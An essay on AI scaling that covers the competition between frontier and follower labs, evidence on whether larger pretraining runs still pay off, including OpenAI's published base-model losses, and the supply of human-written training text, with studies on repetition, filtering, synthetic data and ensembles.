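Much depends on the assumption that everyone benefits equally from better methods. A leader that keeps its discoveries secret would slow its followers down. But a leader uses most of its research computing to find out what works, and a follower that learns the answer can skip much of that computing. Denain and Wu give MiniMax as a possible example. Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, and MiniMax used a larger share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI did. But Z.ai, which is also behind the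 frontier, did not use a larger share than OpenAI, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

A stronger objection is that customers don't buy lower loss. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which all three MIT authors co-wrote, shows that the result depends on how one measures a model's ability. The two developers must eventually converge on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on an exam, but they may not on a measure without one. If ability grows with the logarithm of compute, the frontier developer's lead widens every year. If it grows with the logarithm of that logarithm, the lead settles at a fixed size. Under mild conditions, the poor developer catches up only on measures that grow even more slowly.

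The table above shows both outcomes. In year 10 the gap in loss is less than half its peak, but the $1,000 model's reducible loss is seven times the frontier model's, up from 1.2 times in year 1. Suppose the chance of an error at each step of a task is proportional to reducible loss, and the $1,000 model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps in year 10. It then has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while the frontier model has the same chance of completing about 500. A customer who wants a short piece of code and checks it at once will hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to hand over a week's work may pay a great deal more for the frontier model.

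Some buyers care only about which model is best. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes entirely to the top performer, however small its lead. Gundlach and colleagues had already conceded that small differences could matter a lot in competitive settings.

Spending data support both sides. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year although much cheaper models were available. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, attributes this largely to its models having fallen behind OpenAI's in practical quality. That suggests customers respond to modest differences between the best models, though he mentions other possible causes, including the season, and revenue still grew 45 per cent over the previous quarter. But frontier models' share of spending fell in Ramp's study, which suggests that some buyers find a cheaper model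 good enough.

Even when customers pay for a better model, its lead can be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that most new abilities will be widely available in less than a year, so a company can't rely on one model for long and has to keep developing better ones. In the affordability test, this means the company has fewer months to earn back what it spent on each model, and each successor may cost more.

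For a few years, the leading laboratories may be able to keep scaling by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Josh You (2026) argues in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that scaling further after that would require an economic transformation. Without AI revenue on that scale, larger training runs will become too expensive, even if each one still lowers the loss as much as the formula predicts.

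## Have larger pretraining runs stopped paying?

A lab may be able to afford a larger pretraining run and still gain too little from it. For years, outsiders could judge those gains only from released models and from what employees told journalists. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and late 2025, then fell steeply in 2026.

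### The reports of late 2024

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects what employees of three laboratories told reporters. According to these accounts, OpenAI's Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but by the end its lead over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model was improving more slowly than the company had hoped, despite more data and computing power. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its series, because its performance did not match its size and cost.

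These reports carried more weight because Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and long argued for scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". At NeurIPS that December, he predicted that pretraining in its familiar form would end because the supply of internet text was not growing with computing power. A year later, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, a research company with far less computing power than its rivals, so he had a commercial reason to prefer new ideas to larger runs.

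Altman replied that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company saw no evidence of progress levelling off, but added that progress could stop at any time. Both men were selling models and raising money, and neither backed his reply with loss figures.

The report about Orion is less damaging to the case for larger pretraining runs than it sounds, because GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 came from a much larger increase in compute. When OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote that each half-step in the version number had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute, so a full step would mean roughly a hundred times. In the worked example using the original Chinchilla constants, going from 10^23 to 10^25 operations lowers the loss by 0.150, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by a further 0.043. Even a model that followed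 the scaling law perfectly would therefore improve by less than a third as much in the second step as in the first.

Orion's progress during training also fits the scaling law. A quarter of the way through a run with ten times GPT-4's compute, a model has used 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, which should make it modestly better than GPT-4. But because of the learning-rate schedule, an unfinished run performs worse than a finished run with the same compute, so roughly matching GPT-4 at that point was not a sign of trouble. The employees may have known of a proper forecast that Orion missed, but the press reported only their disappointment, which they could have felt even if Orion had matched the scaling law's prediction exactly.

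### What GPT-4.5 could do

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. It charged $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, its standard model. In the launch announcement, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model it had trained to reason at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
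|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin on factual questions, where a model must have learned the answer during training. On science, mathematics and programming, however, it scored lower than a model that cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. GPT-4.5 cost about 68 times as much per input token.

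In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July. It offered GPT-4.1 as the replacement, which it said performed similarly or better on many important tasks at a much lower cost. The withdrawal is good evidence that GPT-4.5 wasn't worth its price to most of those customers, but not that the larger run had failed to produce a better predictor of text. Losses that OpenAI later published suggest that it had succeeded. thezvi notes that GPT-4.5 scores about the same on OpenAI's chart as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later, and treats GPT-4.5's greater size as the exception to a long stretch without pretraining progress.

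Google claimed large pretraining gains before OpenAI published anything. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of the Gemini project, credited better pretraining and better post-training. He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was "as big as we've ever seen" and that there were no walls in sight. This contradicts the gloomy reports about Google a year earlier, but Vinyals gave neither a loss figure nor the amount of compute, so the gains may have come from a much larger run, a better method, or both.

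### OpenAI publishes its losses

The chart OpenAI published with Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well the company's base models predict a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of their training data. Pachocki gives approximate losses for three models in the text. Microsoft later ran the same test on its own model, MAI-Base-2. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability.

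| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the true next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

Small differences in loss per token compound over a passage. For a ten-token line of code, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 9,000 of predicting the exact line, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1 in 2,000.

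OpenAI associates each level with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively, which later became the basis for reasoning models. The company had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results. He admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi also questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from the lower loss, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once.

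The timing is easier to establish. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the losses plotted against release date. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the slower rate and just under one year at the faster rate.

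Even the slower rate overstates progress after GPT-4. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, which is more than the fitted line falls in three years, so there can have been very little net progress in the rest of that period. thezvi sees improvement resuming with GPT-5.3 and continuing to GPT-6.2, with a further gap to an unreleased internal model. People who said in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were right about the models it was selling, except for GPT-4.5.

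OpenAI published the figures to support a policy proposal. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He expects models to gain further major abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. At the 2026 rate, a laboratory at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months. His forecast could be wrong, but a company would have little reason to propose such a limit if it expected pretraining to stop improving.

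### Why the loss stood still and then fell

OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems doing part of the research. It adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. Since this explanation combines research with compute, we can't tell from it how much of the fall came from larger runs.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, gives a more detailed account. It starts from a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before Spud, then fixed its problems, applied all its accumulated improvements, and used computing power it had not yet managed to use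 in a successful run. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for several increases in scale, possibly overlapping.

On this account, the stall was a failure of execution and the fall is a backlog clearing, so the pace may not last. gw does not claim to have proved this, but treats it as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one. The claim of two years of failure rests on what the commenter calls common knowledge, and GPT-4.5 does not fit it well, since OpenAI completed that large run during the same period. Still, the account agrees with OpenAI's own explanation, and it doesn't assume that large models hit a limit in 2024 or that a sudden breakthrough came in 2026.

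OpenAI's models also improved faster while their loss stayed flat. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, points out that the best score on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that OpenAI's models were responsible. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025.

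This progress would not show up in the loss because, as OpenAI acknowledges, letting a model reason in writing before it answers greatly increases what it can do but does not lower its pretraining loss. A flat loss between 2023 and 2025 could therefore mean that OpenAI put its effort into reasoning because each dollar went further there, as Epoch AI believes it did with GPT-5. It could also mean that OpenAI tried hard to improve pretraining and could not. Both may be partly true.

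### Is the shape of the curve real?

Thezvi reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI scaling, suspects the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could hide an improvement on the chart. GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. A model that gives the whole file the same probability in both cases has a loss per token of 0.91 with the old tokenizer and 0.958 with the new one, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. An improvement of nearly 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would then not show up on the chart.

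That would make the stall look worse than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026. To lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 without improving the model, OpenAI would have had to adopt a tokenizer that splits the same code into about 20 per cent more tokens, which would also have made its models more expensive to run.

The test set also contains only a small amount of held-out code, as OpenAI admits, so the order of models with nearly equal losses may be due to chance. However, every model was tested on the same sample, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect all of them. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one in 2026.

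A more important limitation is that the test contains only code. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training text, its models would predict code better without necessarily predicting anything else better. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and says it reported code because its researchers rely on that number most today. In March 2026, at about the time the loss began to fall, the company merged its separate line of programming models into GPT-5.4. Its base models may have received more code from then on, although OpenAI has not said so. Results on a second test set of ordinary prose would show how much this matters.

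Two other companies have since reported their models' losses. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that Microsoft's base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, which he placed in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test and the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable, as thezvi points out. Microsoft's loss is far below GPT-4's, which suggests that the fall OpenAI reported is not just an artefact of its own measurements. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his team published the 2020 scaling law. He sees drawbacks in using loss to set limits on development, but he calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be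 after pretraining.

### What the dates leave out

OpenAI's chart plots the loss against dates, but whether larger runs are still worthwhile depends on how the loss changes with training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the chart as support for his argument from the year before that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring. But he too would like to see the chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates.

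Progress can accelerate over time even when returns to compute are diminishing, as a worked example from the Chinchilla formula shows. Suppose a laboratory trains models with 10^24 operations for three years, then goes to 10^25 and 10^26 within nine months. Its loss stays at 1.900 for three years and then drops to 1.795, at a rate of 0.14 a year. Plotted by date, this looks like a stall followed by a dramatic acceleration, but the scaling law has held throughout, and the second tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by only about 70 per cent as much as the first.

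Conversely, OpenAI may have found much better training methods and increased its compute only slightly, in which case each dollar bought far more in 2026 than before. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know the training compute of each model on the chart.

Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. That comes to 14.6 million chip-hours, or $58 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. The middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 is about 184 million chip-hours on the older, slower H100.

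MAI-Base-2 matches GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting OpenAI's code, and GPT-4.5 matches the slightly older GPT-5.5, so MAI-Base-2 is probably at least as good at this as GPT-4.5. If so, Microsoft reached the same level with less than a tenth of the chip-hours and, at the assumed price, about 15 per cent of GPT-4.5's estimated $390 million cost. Part of the difference comes from faster chips. Much of the rest probably comes from better methods, some of which Microsoft may have got from OpenAI, whose technology it is licensed to use. So a run that was a poor investment in early 2025 could have been a good one eighteen months later.

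### Loss against compute at one small company

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) has the kind of plot Raschka asks for, though at a much smaller scale. Magic, a start-up trying to build models for programming and AI research, trained a series of models with the same methods and labelled them e21 to e24 after the power of ten of their training compute. It measured their loss in bits per byte on text kept out of training. These are the company's own results. The table adds the gain from each step.

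| Run | Private code | Gain | Research papers | Gain | Mathematical reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e21 | 0.246 | | 0.527 | | 0.890 | |
| e22 | 0.222 | 0.024 | 0.463 | 0.064 | 0.770 | 0.120 |
| e23 | 0.202 | 0.020 | 0.407 | 0.056 | 0.647 | 0.123 |
| e24 | 0.194 | 0.008 | 0.383 | 0.024 | 0.587 | 0.060 |

The last step still lowers the loss on all three tests, but the reduction is only 40 to 49 per cent as large as in the step before. With the original Chinchilla constants, a tenfold step should give a reduction about 70 per cent as large as the one before, so at first sight Magic's largest run departs from the scaling law.

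The run labels are too coarse to support that conclusion. Magic says it matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about half of GPT-3's compute, or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations, apparently in the e23 run. If e22 used exactly 10^22 operations, the step between the two runs was sixteenfold. The company describes the next step as tenfold, but the costs it gives, about $0.5 million and $4 million, suggest eightfold. Uneven steps would make the last gain look smaller than it should, though probably not by enough to explain the whole shortfall.

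The shortfall is also about the same on every test. On code, papers and mathematics, the e24 run did as well as we would expect from three times the compute of e23 if the earlier gains had continued. If the cause were the unpredictability of the text itself, the shortfall would probably appear at different points on the three tests, because each kind of text has its own limit on how well it can be predicted. A cause common to the whole run is more likely, such as uneven compute, imperfect settings or too little fresh text, but we can't tell which from one run.

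Magic instead emphasises how its methods compare with those of other companies. By its estimate, DeepSeek's V4 Pro needed 48 times as much compute to reach the same loss on private code, 45 times as much on research papers and 127 times as much on mathematical reasoning. Training a model as good as e24 with DeepSeek's methods would cost over $100 million, while Magic spent $4 million. Magic attributes the difference to dozens of changes to model design, training procedure and data selection, whose effects multiply.

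Magic had good reasons to publish flattering numbers, since it competes with laboratories that have far more chips. It took some precautions, such as removing test documents that overlapped with its training data and having another company, Fireworks, check the rival models' scores. But part of the apparent efficiency comes from specialisation, because Magic chose training data that favoured programming and research over subjects such as local news and sport, while DeepSeek built a model for general use. Microsoft makes a more modest claim, that pretraining MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times as efficient as pretraining the same DeepSeek model, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*.

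Magic's largest run also used less compute than DeepSeek-V3's did in 2024, and a small fraction of what a frontier run uses. Its engineers found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones, so some of their improvements may help less at frontier scale. Those that still help at that scale would make large runs more attractive, as well as small ones.

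## Have the laboratories run out of human-written text?

The laboratories have probably not used up human-written text, but good text is scarce enough to affect how they train. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by about 3 per cent, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Without new text, making a model larger helps less and less. A laboratory that runs short can repeat its text, accept worse text or have a model write more. It can also train several models on the same text, which in some experiments works better than training one larger model.

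### How much text is there?

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, cite an early version of it as estimating that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, revised the forecast in 2024 to cover all public text written by people. Their estimate of the supply has four steps:

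1. They use Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web, and estimate that it contains about 250 billion pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their own central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
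3. Much of this text is poor. Judging by experiments with filters, they think developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse.
4. Models can learn from the same text more than once, so the researchers multiply what remains by a factor of up to five.

The result is an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. For example, a fifth of 510 trillion, counted four times, is 408 trillion.

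The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The researchers combined this trend with a projection based on computing power and got a median date of 2028 for running out of text, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. If developers train their models on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the date is about a year earlier.

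The date is the year when a single training run would use the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect progress to stop then, because they thought synthetic data and more efficient training would probably make up for the shortage. They were less hopeful about finding more human text. Private messages and closed social networks might raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but at the current pace of growth that would delay exhaustion by only a year and a half. Using the messages would also seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write is even less practical, since ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

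### How close were the training sets of 2026?

If the trend had continued from 2024, the largest training sets of 2026 would have had nearly 60 trillion tokens. This is hard to check because the leading American laboratories rarely say how much text they use. DeepSeek did report that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024.

We can roughly estimate how many tokens the largest pretraining runs use from their training compute. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations for these runs. The token count also depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, which is about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. Mohri and colleagues use 600, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models exceed the Chinchilla rule by up to 100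 times, which would mean up to 2,000 tokens per parameter.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Share of the 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 10% |
| 600 | 370 billion | 224 trillion | 56% |
| 2,000 | 200 billion | 408 trillion | 102% |

The largest training runs may use as little as a tenth of the effective stock of human-written text, or as much as all of it. The high figures are uncertain because Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that models near the frontier tended to exceed the Chinchilla rule's recommended amount of training data by less than small models did. Training sets also contain synthetic text, which doesn't use up the human supply.

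In this table, the laboratories closest to running out of text are those that train comparatively small models to save on running costs. A laboratory short of text could move up the table and train a larger model on fewer tokens, at least until it reached the first row. A shortage of text therefore doesn't immediately prevent a laboratory from building a larger model, although it makes the model more expensive to serve.

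The best text runs out much sooner. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public collection, keeps about 1 per cent of the web pages it started from, or 3.8 trillion tokens. Training on it four times gives about 15 trillion tokens, less than the 20 trillion that the Chinchilla rule recommends for a dense model with a trillion parameters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as areas where text is especially scarce.

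These estimates also count text that a laboratory may not be able to obtain. Website owners can block the programs that collect pages, and publishers can demand licence fees or sue. Much of the remaining text belongs to rival platforms, so no single laboratory is likely to get all of it. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on data from partnerships and its own datasets, some of them generated by smaller models, as well as public data. The Allen Institute has tried to solve the same problem with FlexOlmo, a modular design that lets organisations contribute a separately trained expert instead of their text.

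### What the GPT-4.5 team said

In an April 2025 video, members of the team that trained GPT-4.5 said "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce", as quoted in Weights & Biases' summary, *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. According to the summary, computing power had grown quickly while the supply of good data had not. The team estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn the same things. It expected researchers to start "stacking data efficiency wins 10% here 20% there", as they had long done with compute. Ten improvements of 10 per cent make training about 2.6 times as efficient.

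This is better evidence of a data shortage than Rovatsos's passing remark about GPT-5, because it comes from people who had just trained OpenAI's largest model. Compute was still limited in at least one respect, however. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power for the run, so the team had to spread it over several.

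According to Weights & Biases, the team found that a lower pretraining loss still made the model better at everything, whereas teaching it to reason in one domain often didn't help in others. The team didn't say that larger models had stopped improving. OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell steeply in 2026, so the shortage of text can't have been a fixed limit, though we don't know how much of the fall came from better use of the same text.

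### Reading the same text again

Until recently, most developers trained a model on each text only once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much repeating text hurts performance. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher.

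From these runs they derived a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Times the model reads the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
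|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × the original | |
| 4 | 3.7 × | 91% |
| 16 | 10.5 × | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 × | 36% |
| no limit | 16 × | |

In the earlier example, a laboratory ran out of text at 3.2 trillion tokens. Its next tenfold increase in compute required 11 trillion tokens, and it could make up the difference by training on its text four times. The tenfold increase after that required 39 trillion, which would take more than 20 passes through the same text. Repetition can therefore cover a shortage of text for about one tenfold increase in compute, after which it becomes wasteful.

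More recent work suggests that repetition can also do harm. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each model trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. The second pass over the text was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh text. In models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes. In models with 300, this took about ten. About a quarter of the models for which they could check ended up worse than if they had been trained on the text only once. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues cannot represent such a result.

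In these experiments, the damage from rereading text was roughly proportional to the number of extra readings and the size of the model, and inversely proportional to the amount of different text. Doubling the model without adding text therefore makes each repeat about twice as harmful. With a billion tokens, the best number of readings fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. With half a billion tokens, the fitted formula predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and about five readings. Beyond that point, it predicts that using more compute for a larger model or more readings will increase the loss.

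This resembles the limit on large models that Penn and others announced in 2025, but its cause is the fixed supply of text. It also depends on how developers train their models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the harm from repetition as a penalty added to the usual scaling law. Much stronger weight decay removes about 70 per cent of that penalty. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which discourages memorisation. Large collections of text may also tolerate more repetition. Yan (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, bases this conclusion on a mathematical analysis of a much simpler kind of model, with some support from experiments on language models.

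### Using the text that filters remove

Strict filtering often leads to repetition, because a laboratory that discards most of the web has to train its model on the rest many times. Mohri and colleagues tested whether keeping everything would work better. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept 2 per cent of the sample and the loosest about half. They trained models of different sizes on each version until further training stopped helping.

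The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, and further training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the filtered versions. The researchers then added deliberate junk, such as web pages with their words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters learned something even from these. If the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" is scrambled, "France" and "Paris" still appear together, which is a clue that they are related. Mohri and colleagues expect, however, that a model would learn the wrong capital if enough pages named it. In a small check on four exam subjects, they found far more pages that supported the correct answers than pages that contradicted them.

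If this holds for much larger models, the usable share of the web rises with compute instead of staying at a constant 10 to 40 per cent, as the forecast assumes. The stock of usable text would then grow as laboratories need more of it, but that may take a long time. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that dropping the filter would start to help at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs they cite. This is a very long extrapolation, since their experiments used pools of at most 10 billion tokens. Filtering is still worthwhile at the amounts of compute used today.

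Developers can also make up for a shortage of text with other material. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could help as much as doubling the text, even for tasks in ordinary language.

### Having models write the text

Synthetic data can supply any number of tokens, but text that a model writes from its own knowledge adds no new observations of the world. The risk of model collapse from training on unselected AI text is a separate problem. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data most promising in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results and discard errors.

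*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest controlled comparisons for ordinary prose. The team, mostly at Meta, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used an existing model with 7 billion parameters to produce two kinds of synthetic text. One was real web pages rewritten either in clear encyclopaedic English or as questions and answers, and the other was new textbook chapters written from keywords or outlines.

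When the amount of training data was large, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was about 30 per cent. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Text generated by a model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but using a model with 70 billion gave no further improvement.

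Synthetic text thus seems to work best as a supplement to human text. It may also help large models less, since the bigger models in the study tolerated a high share of it less well. Because Kang and colleagues compared it with unfiltered web text, some of the gain may have come from cleaning up low-quality pages, which a good filter could also partly do.

The computation needed to rewrite existing pages as training text should not be a great obstacle at the frontier. A 7-billion-parameter model uses about 14 billion operations to write one token. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 600 billion operations for the same token, so writing it adds only 2 or 3 per cent to the training computation, or roughly twice that if we include reading the original page.

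Some developers have other reservations. In its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) says that abilities "should be learned, not inherited" and argues that models which gain their intelligence by imitating another model are harder to steer.

### When several models beat one larger model

Kim and colleagues asked what a laboratory should do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. To imitate that situation on a small scale, they used only 200 million tokens of web text and trained models far larger than is usual for that amount.

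They began with the usual methods, reading the text more often and making the model larger. Both failed after a while because the models overfitted. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then searched for better settings at each size and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, larger models were always better, and the loss followed the formula

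L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula implies that even an infinitely large model, trained this way on this text, would have a loss of 3.43.

Next they trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same text, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. They combined these models into an ensemble by averaging their scores for every candidate next token and turning the averages into probabilities. An ensemble of three, with 900 million parameters in total, already had a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

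| Method, all with the same 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best result with the usual settings | 3.75 |
| One 300-million-parameter model, better settings | 3.57 |
| One infinitely large model, better settings | 3.43 (extrapolated) |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 |
| Unlimited number of such models, with settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 (extrapolated) |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 (extrapolated) |

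With the usual settings, a developer would need about five times as much text to match the last row. That figure depends on several extrapolations, but the team did train an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched what the usual settings would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

Kim and colleagues explain the advantage with an existing theory. A text often contains several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on whichever it learns first. One model might recognise a French town by its spelling and another by the words around it. Models that start from different random values learn different clues, and averaging their outputs combines them. The models in the best ensembles were trained on the text twice as many times as the best single models, with half the weight decay. Each one overfitted more, but the researchers think this may have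 helped the models learn different things.

A single model can replace the ensemble and keep most of its improvement. The team had the eight models generate new text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, which preserved 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement while needing an eighth of the compute to run. That loss was still below the limit for a single model trained directly on the original text. Even when a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text, a new model of the same size outperformed it, provided that the new model was also trained on the original text.

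The method also worked on the realistic task of further training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens answered 40.6 per cent of the test questions correctly on average, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on 73 billion.

These results show that a laboratory can have a reason to combine models even if it can still afford to train a larger one. The ensemble uses more compute than a single model of the same size, and the reason to train it is that text is scarce. Enlarging a single model does bring diminishing returns here, but much of the loss that a larger model cannot remove comes from how a single model learns from limited text.

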